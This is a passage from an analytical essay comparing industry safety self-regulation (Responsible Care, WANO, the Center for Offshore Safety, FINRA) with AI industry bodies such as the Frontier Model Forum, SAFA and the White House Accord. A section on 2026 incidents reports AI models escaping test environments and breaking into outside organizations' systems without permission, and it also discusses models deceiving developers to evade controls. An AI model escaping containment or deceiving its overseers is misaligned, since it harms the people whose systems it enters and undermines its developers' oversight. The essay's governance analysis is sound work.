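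The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than the others, and they polluted more than similar companies. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, and progress sped up after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that stayed out.

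It is less certain that members were slower than that they were no faster. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this method had little data to use. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticized the data on output. A plant that had cut production by 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

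A bigger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If they joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce, the program would look worse than it was. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for something that affects a company's decision to join but not pollution at the plant in question. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs the company less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. That makes its Louisiana plant more likely to be in the program, although nothing about that plant has changed.

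The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this was equivalent to losing

15.9 ÷ 4 ≈ 4 years of progress

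The draft used fewer plants and found no difference in most of its calculations, so the 15.9 percent figure is probably not very precise. But neither version found that membership made the average plant cleaner.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Members had more of these, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants, but they inferred from their model that companies with more dangerous plants were more likely to join. After adjusting for this, they estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the program and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 percent.

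Their method assumes that strict rules on air pollutants encourage companies to join but do not themselves prevent accidents. This seems reasonable, since equipment that cleans a plant's exhaust does nothing to stop a worker from falling. The size of the estimate is harder to accept. The data include 7,929 plant-years for members. At 4.31 per 100, members would have had

7,929 × 0.0431 ≈ 342 accidents

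which is more than the 304 that every plant in the study had between them, members and non-members together. The result was also significant only at the 10 percent level, a lenient standard, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant at all. When the two economists instead matched members' plants with similar outsiders, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. A benefit of about that size is believable and would still be worth having.

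Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think cost may explain why the program reduced accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal bills, and managers can prevent many accidents by giving safety more attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company gained little by releasing less of them. INPO had a similar advantage in reducing scrams.

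### Certification by outsiders

Critics had doubted the program from early on. It required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 member facilities with nine questions. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by people from other chemical companies, but when the campaign group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were able and willing to provide the information.

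Responsible Care had meanwhile lost much of its purpose. The law imposed 13 percent of the program's requirements in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, according to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). In 2002 the association decided to make members hire accredited outside auditors. The audits began in 2005, every member had to pass one by the end of 2007, and companies must renew their certificates every three years.

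Third-party certification was the remedy that many critics had asked for, and it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Serious accidents are rare enough that the second study could have missed a modest benefit. The first is less likely to have missed one, because plants report their emissions every year.

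The auditors check whether a company has a system for managing safety and pollution. They do not require any particular level of emissions, so a company can pass without cutting its emissions. There may also have been less left to gain on accidents. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that members had no significant advantage in accidents between 1995 and 2010. Either the early benefit had faded, or the rest of the industry had caught up.

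King has since written, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credits this research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies of certification do not support that optimism. The American Chemistry Council reports good results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that outside auditors cover nearly 1,200 facilities and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 percent since 2017. Its *Responsible Care Companies Achieve Trifecta of Record Safety Performance* (2025) announced record lows in transportation, process and worker safety incidents. These figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether members do better than non-members. Canada's association nonetheless agreed in February 2026 to make the American certification its members' only option, according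 to the American Chemistry Council (2026).

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, and radioactive material spread across Europe. On 15 May 1989 about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The chairman of Britain's main electricity producer and the Soviet minister of atomic energy hosted the meeting. WANO now has about 130 members, which run some 460 reactors. Only companies that operate nuclear facilities can join, which excludes firms that just design or supply reactors.

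WANO's peer reviews resemble INPO's plant evaluations and are also confidential, but WANO started slowly. It carried out its first review in 1992 and did not oblige members to accept them until 2006. Until Fukushima a plant could expect a review once every six years, whereas in 1991 INPO was returning to each American plant about every 17 months:

72 months ÷ 17 months ≈ 4 INPO evaluations for each WANO review

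WANO also gave plants no grade, so a chief executive did not have to explain a 5 to a room full of peers.

The larger difference was that WANO had no powerful international regulator to back up its reviews. Meserve (2009), in *The global nuclear safety regime*, explained that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, could inspect a plant's safety only if the country invited it, and could not even recommend sanctions. Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, thought a powerful world regulator was implausible because countries would not give up control of their energy supply. A plant that ignored WANO would therefore face serious consequences only if its own country's regulator was strong. Meserve also warned that an accident anywhere would hurt nuclear power everywhere, so operators worldwide depended on one another's safety, as American utilities did.

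On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of them melted down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami* (2012) reported that TEPCO acknowledged in October 2012 that it could have avoided the crisis. Two months later the company admitted that it had long neglected measures against severe accidents while it fixed minor problems to improve its operating record, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Nuclear Plant Operator Admits Some Safety Measures Neglected* (2012). A plant can therefore score well on everyday reliability and still be unprepared for a disaster.

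WANO's reviews were poorly suited to finding this problem. After the accident, Felgate, its managing director, said WANO was adding emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design to its work. So these subjects were not part of its work before 2011, and a review team had no clear duty to ask what TEPCO would do if seawater flooded its emergency generators. WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted that the industry had been overconfident and that WANO had not applied the lessons of past accidents to reactor design. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) adds that safety reviews often assumed that an accident would affect only one reactor at a site.

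Some members had also not been meeting their obligations. In 2011 Felgate presented a list of likely changes that included making members more accountable for them. In 2013 Stricker's successor, Jacques Regaldo, told the journalist Dalrymple that every reactor was now reporting incidents to WANO, whereas some had previously never reported any. Those reactors had probably had incidents and not reported them.

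INPO probably would not have prevented the Fukushima accident in WANO's place. INPO (2012) concluded that both TEPCO and the wider nuclear industry had been unprepared for such conditions. Visiting reviewers would probably have shared TEPCO's blind spot, as reviewers had shared the operator's at Davis-Besse. Closer reviews might have improved TEPCO's emergency plans, but only the government could have ordered the company to protect the plant against a larger tsunami or shut it down. A Japanese parliamentary commission found in 2012 that the regulator had been too close to the industry to do its job.

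WANO then became much more like INPO. It planned to grow from 170 staff in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014. Each plant now gets a review every four years, with a follow-up visit halfway through, and a rating from 1 to 5. WANO also reviews each company's headquarters, where Pate had located the trouble at Philadelphia Electric. Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive, described these changes in Nuclear Engineering International in 2018. He stressed that WANO still did not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, although reviewers now take the design into account. Part of the gap that Stricker had identified therefore remains.

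The reports also remain secret. In 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, said that it should publish its reviews. Regaldo rejected this, using INPO's argument about frankness. He declined to tell Dalrymple even the results of a review of WANO's own offices, even though that review depended much less on workers being frank about each other's mistakes.

Prozesky said that WANO members had made around 6,000 safety improvements since Fukushima and that nuclear safety had improved overall. Safety may well have improved, but a count of improvements does not show how much they reduced the risk. Nearly every operator in the world belongs to WANO, so researchers have the same trouble measuring its effect as they have measuring INPO's.

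### The Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Transocean, the rig's owner, had surveyed its crews a few weeks earlier. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite the survey's finding that 46 percent of respondents felt some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A body that circulates incident data would have struggled to collect it from these crews.

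INPO officials advised the presidential commission on the spill that August. Claims Journal reported that Michael Morris, the chairman of a utility with a nuclear plant, believed that a body like INPO would have spread the lessons about well pressure long before the accident. Marvin Fertel, the head of the nuclear industry's lobby group, acknowledged that competition differs from one industry to another but thought that parts of the model must be transferable. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

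In January 2011 the Deepwater Horizon commission recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute. It relied mainly on the example of INPO, though it also discussed Responsible Care, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran say was its model. The commission recognized that INPO would be hard to copy. Unlike utilities with local monopolies, oil companies compete for places to drill and guard their technology, and they range from global corporations to small specialists.

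The commission was especially concerned about who would run the institute. The obvious candidate was the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, which already wrote many of its technical standards. But API also lobbied for the industry and had a long record of opposing stricter safety rules, so the commission considered it unfit to police its own members. The commission added that API's standards had come to reflect what almost any company could manage rather than best practice. Federal rules were weaker as a result, because regulators had relied on those standards in writing them.

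API set up the Center for Offshore Safety two months later, as part of itself. API's members pay for both the center and API's lobbying, and a center that publicly criticized a large oil company would create a problem for API. That would be true even if, as the center's defenders could say, API had the technical experts and the center kept out of lobbying. INPO has always left lobbying to other groups.

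Membership in the center is voluntary. Federal rules require every offshore operator to have a safety management system and, under a 2013 revision, to have independent auditors check it. The center accredits auditors, writes guidance and collects incident data from its members. It publishes the data as combined totals, without company names. This arrangement resembles Responsible Care after 2005 more than it does INPO.

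In 2016 a National Academies committee on offshore safety called for an independent industry safety organization of the kind the commission had proposed. The committee evidently did not think the center had filled that role in the five years since API created it. This judgment concerns the center's structure, not its results. Outsiders cannot tell from the combined totals whether the center's members have fewer accidents than other companies.

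### The three bodies compared with INPO

| | INPO | Responsible Care (US) | WANO | Center for Offshore Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
| Who joins | Every US nuclear operator | Members of the trade association, a minority of companies | Nearly all nuclear operators worldwide | Offshore companies that choose to |
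| Who inspects | INPO staff and peers | The company itself; outside auditors since 2005 | Peers from other operators | Outside auditors |
| What happens to a failing member | Poor grade in front of peers, higher premiums, word to the NRC | Expulsion in theory | Poor rating and a follow-up visit; the rest depends on the country | Mostly up to the federal regulator |
| What researchers or the body measured | Far fewer scrams; INPO's share unknown | Pollution no better than at other companies; perhaps fewer accidents in the early years | Incidents and plant performance, with almost no outsiders to compare | Combined incident totals for members |

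Responsible Care's main weakness was that it never required results. In 2000, the lack of outside inspectors seemed an equally good explanation for the program's shortcomings, and King and Lenox argued that such a program needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The association later brought in outside inspectors but gave them no emissions targets to enforce, and the change had no effect on emissions. The program may have reduced accidents, but companies had their own financial reasons to do that.

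WANO did not have a strong regulator behind it in every country. Its reviews before Fukushima were also too infrequent and too narrow, but INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that even frequent, accurate criticism can fail until a government is prepared to close the plant.

The Center for Offshore Safety is not independent of the industry's lobby, which is enough to explain why outside experts kept asking for a different body. Nobody has shown what effect the center has had on accidents, so its lack of independence cannot explain that effect.

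## AI industry bodies from 2023 to 2026

AI companies founded their first joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, after four months of warnings but without a disaster. Responsible Care, WANO and the Center for Offshore Safety all began after disasters that killed people or spread radiation across a continent.

### Warnings and promises in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no major developer stopped. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put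 the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

A utility executive dismissed *The China Syndrome* as unscientific in 1979, but in 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies were among those warning about the dangers of AI. Skeptics suspected them of talking about extinction to advertise how powerful their products were, or of favoring licensing because it would keep out smaller competitors. These suspicions are hard to test because an executive could have signed the same statement whether or not he was sincere.

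On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their models from theft. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The commitments had no legal force, and nobody had the job of inspecting the companies for compliance.

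### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum runs workshops, publishes technical guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information, which is the closest thing it has to INPO's incident reports. The agreement covers exploitable weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company finds a prompt that gets its model to help with a biological weapon, the same prompt will often work on other companies' models, so a quick private warning could let them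 all fix the problem before many people learn of it.

The Forum cannot inspect a member's systems, score its safety or penalize it. The agreement makes it easier for companies to warn one another, but the public cannot know how often they do so or how often a company keeps an embarrassing problem to itself.

### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled White House plan

In 2026, the companies' first choice was a body backed by the federal government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the Trump administration's June executive order on frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions".

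On 14 July Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The body would vet models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A company would submit each new model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved itself.

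The administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that month on plans for an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

The plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (Li Jia, 李佳), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

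### How FINRA works

In 1938 Congress let brokers regulate themselves through associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency for financial markets. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took its present form in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It now oversees more than 3,000 firms.

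The law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to leave the business. FINRA writes rules, sets the examinations that individual brokers must pass, inspects firms and investigates complaints. It can fine or suspend a firm, and it can bar a person from the industry for life. It gets most of its money from members' fees.

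The SEC supervises FINRA, inspecting it and approving most of its rules before they take effect. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business before the government had reviewed its decision.

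Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious fraud. In 2009 a committee of its board examined why it had not stopped Allen Stanford, whose bank had sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible information that the certificates might be fraudulent. The SEC also missed Stanford's fraud for years, so the case is better evidence of how hard it is to follow up warnings than of a flaw specific to self-regulation.

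An AI body that copied FINRA's structure would need compulsory membership and a supervisor that reviews its decisions, and only Congress or a federal agency could provide these. The supervisor also matters for antitrust law. Courts have often shielded rules like FINRA's from antitrust suits because the SEC oversees them. Competing AI companies that agreed to hold back products for 30 days without such oversight would have a weaker defense.

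### The incidents of 2026

By the summer of 2026, several of the companies had to report that their models had escaped from test environments, the closed computer systems where developers test what a model can do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet during evaluations and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Li Jia reports that during one OpenAI safety test, a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

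In September OpenAI found that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, the company continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

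Some people at OpenAI had apparently seen trouble coming, as some had at Davis-Besse and Babcock & Wilcox. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders disregarded warnings from their own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers.

These incidents all did far less harm than people had warned of in 2023, but they involved outsiders' systems, so they were more than drills. Much like the near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977, they were useful because they showed, while the damage was still limited, how containment fails.

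Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and its sharing agreement was more than a year old. If the first company to discover such an escape warned the others at once, they could have checked their own test environments that week. Nobody outside the Forum knows whether it gave that warning. Meta disclosed its incident in early August and Anthropic reported another in September, but companies can take a long time to find an old escape in their logs, so these dates do not rule out a prompt warning.

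### The plan for SAFA

Talks about a private standards body became public on 14 September, when Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing one and that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working on one with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

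On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Li Jia lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests of models by outsiders before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
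- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had also not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some, but several members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complicated models. SAFA would also have to define a frontier model. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though they could be included later if one of their models were capable enough.

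The group was considering well-known figures from both parties as leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Joe Biden's former science adviser. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Some of these people had not yet been approached.

The companies based their plan on FINRA, but Stan notes that they had not set out any enforcement powers. Without compulsory membership or the SEC, SAFA would write standards as FINRA does but lack most of what makes brokers follow FINRA's. No public sign of a launch had appeared by early December 2026.

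### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was still in force, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, listed as SpaceX in later White House statements. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, were not among them.

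The Accord calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and make sure they do not hack into systems or otherwise enter them in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and see that problems get fixed.

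The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which overlaps with what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want SAFA to do. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

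The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, give these:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | 31 December 2026 |
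| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for its internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, but they are little help in judging how well. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also have to hire the auditors by the end of December, when the body that was supposed to certify them may not exist. A company could meet every deadline in the table with a lenient auditor and weak internal standards. Responsible Care is a discouraging precedent, since its outside auditors made no measurable difference to emissions.

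OpenAI had gone further by then. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. People who work on site can notice things that a visitor would miss, as the General Electric engineers did at Peach Bottom. But OpenAI chose these assessors itself, and no common body has arranged for them to assess its competitors in the same way.

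### AI incident reporting

The plans for SAFA include rules on reporting incidents, and several reporting schemes already exist. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers and volunteers also compile a public AI Incident Database, largely from news reports.

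| Scheme | Who reports | Who can read the reports | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Members, when they choose to | Other members | Can cover them |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, by law | State officials; the public gets anonymous summaries | Mostly left out |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, by law | EU and national regulators | Mostly left out |
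| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Anyone | Only those that become public |
| SAFA | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The legal schemes cover near misses poorly. Under California's law as passed, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company whose model escaped a test environment and got into someone else's computers without hurting anyone might not have to report it.

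The reports also go to officials instead of other developers. A state office can publish a yearly summary, but an engineer at another company needs to know within days which setting allowed the model to escape containment. Nuclear plants had this problem until INPO began screening their reports and sending out the important ones. None of the AI schemes makes anyone responsible for analyzing each incident, writing recommendations and checking that other companies have acted on them.

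How much SB 53 achieves will depend partly on how officials interpret it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. A broad reading of "incident" would give the state more near misses to learn from, though companies would probably resist it.

### The case for these bodies, and the objections

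Supporters of an industry body can point out that most of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for AI companies. A shared body could borrow them, as INPO borrows reactor operators. It could also start within months, but Congress had made little progress before the November elections.

Competition gives the companies another reason to want common rules. Suppose three of them are about to release similar models, and each would like another month of testing. A company that waits alone may lose customers to the other two. If all three have to wait, each gets the extra month without falling behind the others. This works only if everyone who could take those customers also has to wait, so leaving Meta and the open models out of SAFA's first evaluations would weaken the arrangement considerably.

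Meta's opposition is partly about who would write the rules. Zuckerberg and Huang have questioned new AI regulation in general. According to Li Jia, other critics worry specifically that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and shut developers of open models out of setting standards. Three companies would be writing tests that their rivals might later have to pass. Defenders can answer that the rules would depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of who made it. That answer would be more convincing if developers of open models had seats on the working group. The safety problem would also remain, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

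Others object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates, whose company TerraPower had joined INPO in July, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, describes a "string of near misses" and no system for preventing more. Under the proposal, the government would define levels of hazard, as it does for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and say which safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face serious consequences. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organization mainly to have an answer when people are worried.

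The Council on Foreign Relations article is more sympathetic. Its authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the federal standards agency, NIST. They think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable solution, but that its designers would have to solve five problems.

The article begins with funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them, and an agency that was too strict risked losing the business. An AI company that hires its own auditor gives that auditor the same reason to be lenient. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, but even that may not keep it independent if the public members gradually acquire interests in the industry. The article therefore proposes that companies should pay for shared testing tools, but that only money from outside the industry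 should fund decisions about what counts as safe.

This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone else would have to pay, and neither Congress nor the White House had offered to. INPO has always been funded by its members' dues, and it still gave Peach Bottom the lowest possible grade. But a utility could not choose a more lenient evaluator, whereas each signatory of the Accord can choose its auditor.

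The second problem is that outside testers currently get access to a model only if its developer lets them, under a nondisclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A company that expects a bad result can decline. OpenAI's embedded assessors may have better access, but only for as long as OpenAI agrees.

Secrecy would be a harder problem for an AI body than it is for FINRA. Test results that show how a model helps to build a weapon are themselves dangerous, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. If intelligence agencies take over the body for that reason, the public may learn very little. The paper also expresses doubt that allies would accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy.

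The last problem is that nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model is safe. Models soon outgrow the standard tests, and developers keep changing a model after it has passed. Rare behavior is especially easy to miss. Suppose that a model tries to break out of its environment once in every 10,000 tasks. If testers give it 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing this at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 10%

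but in a million tasks after release it would happen about 100 times. A month of testing before release could therefore easily pass a model that later causes trouble every day, and only good incident reports would reveal the problem. Government examiners would have the same difficulty, so this is a reason to be careful about what any certificate means, more than an argument for one kind of body over another.

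| | Who has to take part | Who tests or inspects | Role of government | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Nobody | None | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | Nobody at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | The new body, before release | Would make review a condition of release | Eventually, no US release |
| SAFA, as planned | Undecided | Outsiders; perhaps SAFA too | None | None stated |
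| White House Accord | Nobody; six companies signed | An auditor each company hires | Agrees deadlines with the companies | None |
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers, by law | FINRA | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Fines, suspension, expulsion |

The objections about money and measurement apply to every arrangement in the table. SAFA and the Accord also lack penalties, a weakness the companies cannot fully fix themselves. They could agree by contract to pay fines or delay a release, but a company could still leave the organization and go on selling its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have understood this, since they asked for federal oversight and began planning without it only after the White House plan stalled.

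## Institutions formed after accidents and institutions formed after warnings

The nuclear industry had many warnings before 1979. They led to new federal rules and a new way of estimating risk, and they contributed to the creation of a new regulator, but none led the utilities to inspect one another's plants.

### Reactor warnings before Three Mile Island

The longest argument was about emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test station in Idaho heated a model core 9 inches long (a power reactor's was 144 inches), let its cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. According to Walker, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public while it decided what to do, but they leaked.

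The model differed from a real reactor in more than size, so the tests did not show that a full-size system would fail. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971 and opened public hearings on them the following January. The hearings lasted 125 days and filled 22,380 pages. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had no training in nuclear technology, questioned the AEC's witnesses closely enough to embarrass them. Several of the government's own experts had doubts. Weinberg, who then ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate computer calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments.

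The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit for the metal of the fuel rods in such an accident from 2,300 to 2,200°F. AEC staff expected that some plants would have to cut power by as much as 20 percent. Critics called the changes cosmetic, while the industry said they might be prohibitive. But the warning did lead to better equipment, since Westinghouse redesigned its fuel and manufacturers ran new tests.

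The hearings also badly damaged the AEC's reputation, and Walker thinks they contributed significantly to its abolition. But President Nixon proposed breaking up the agency mainly to reorganize federal energy programs during the energy crisis, and many in the industry hoped a separate regulator would license plants faster. Warnings about safety were therefore only part of the reason the NRC was created.

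The AEC also paid for the Reactor Safety Study, a three-year, $3 million project led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, which appeared as a draft in 1974 and in final form in 1975. His team used fault trees, diagrams that break an accident down into the smaller failures that would have to happen first. Suppose that a plant loses its cooling only if a pump and its backup both fail, and that each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

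1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000

But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both pumps, the total is about

1/10,000 + 1/1,000 = 11 in 10,000

The answer is eleven times as high, so a great deal depends on whether the analysts think of the fire.

Rasmussen's team calculated that serious accidents were very unlikely, and their summary presented this with more confidence than the data justified. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, the NRC responded to heavy criticism by appointing a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC disavowed the summary in January 1979. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, televised the following week, described this as a psychological boost for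 opponents of nuclear power. The Rasmussen study's most useful warning, that small leaks and operators' mistakes could easily lead to a meltdown, received much less attention than its reassuring estimates of overall risk.

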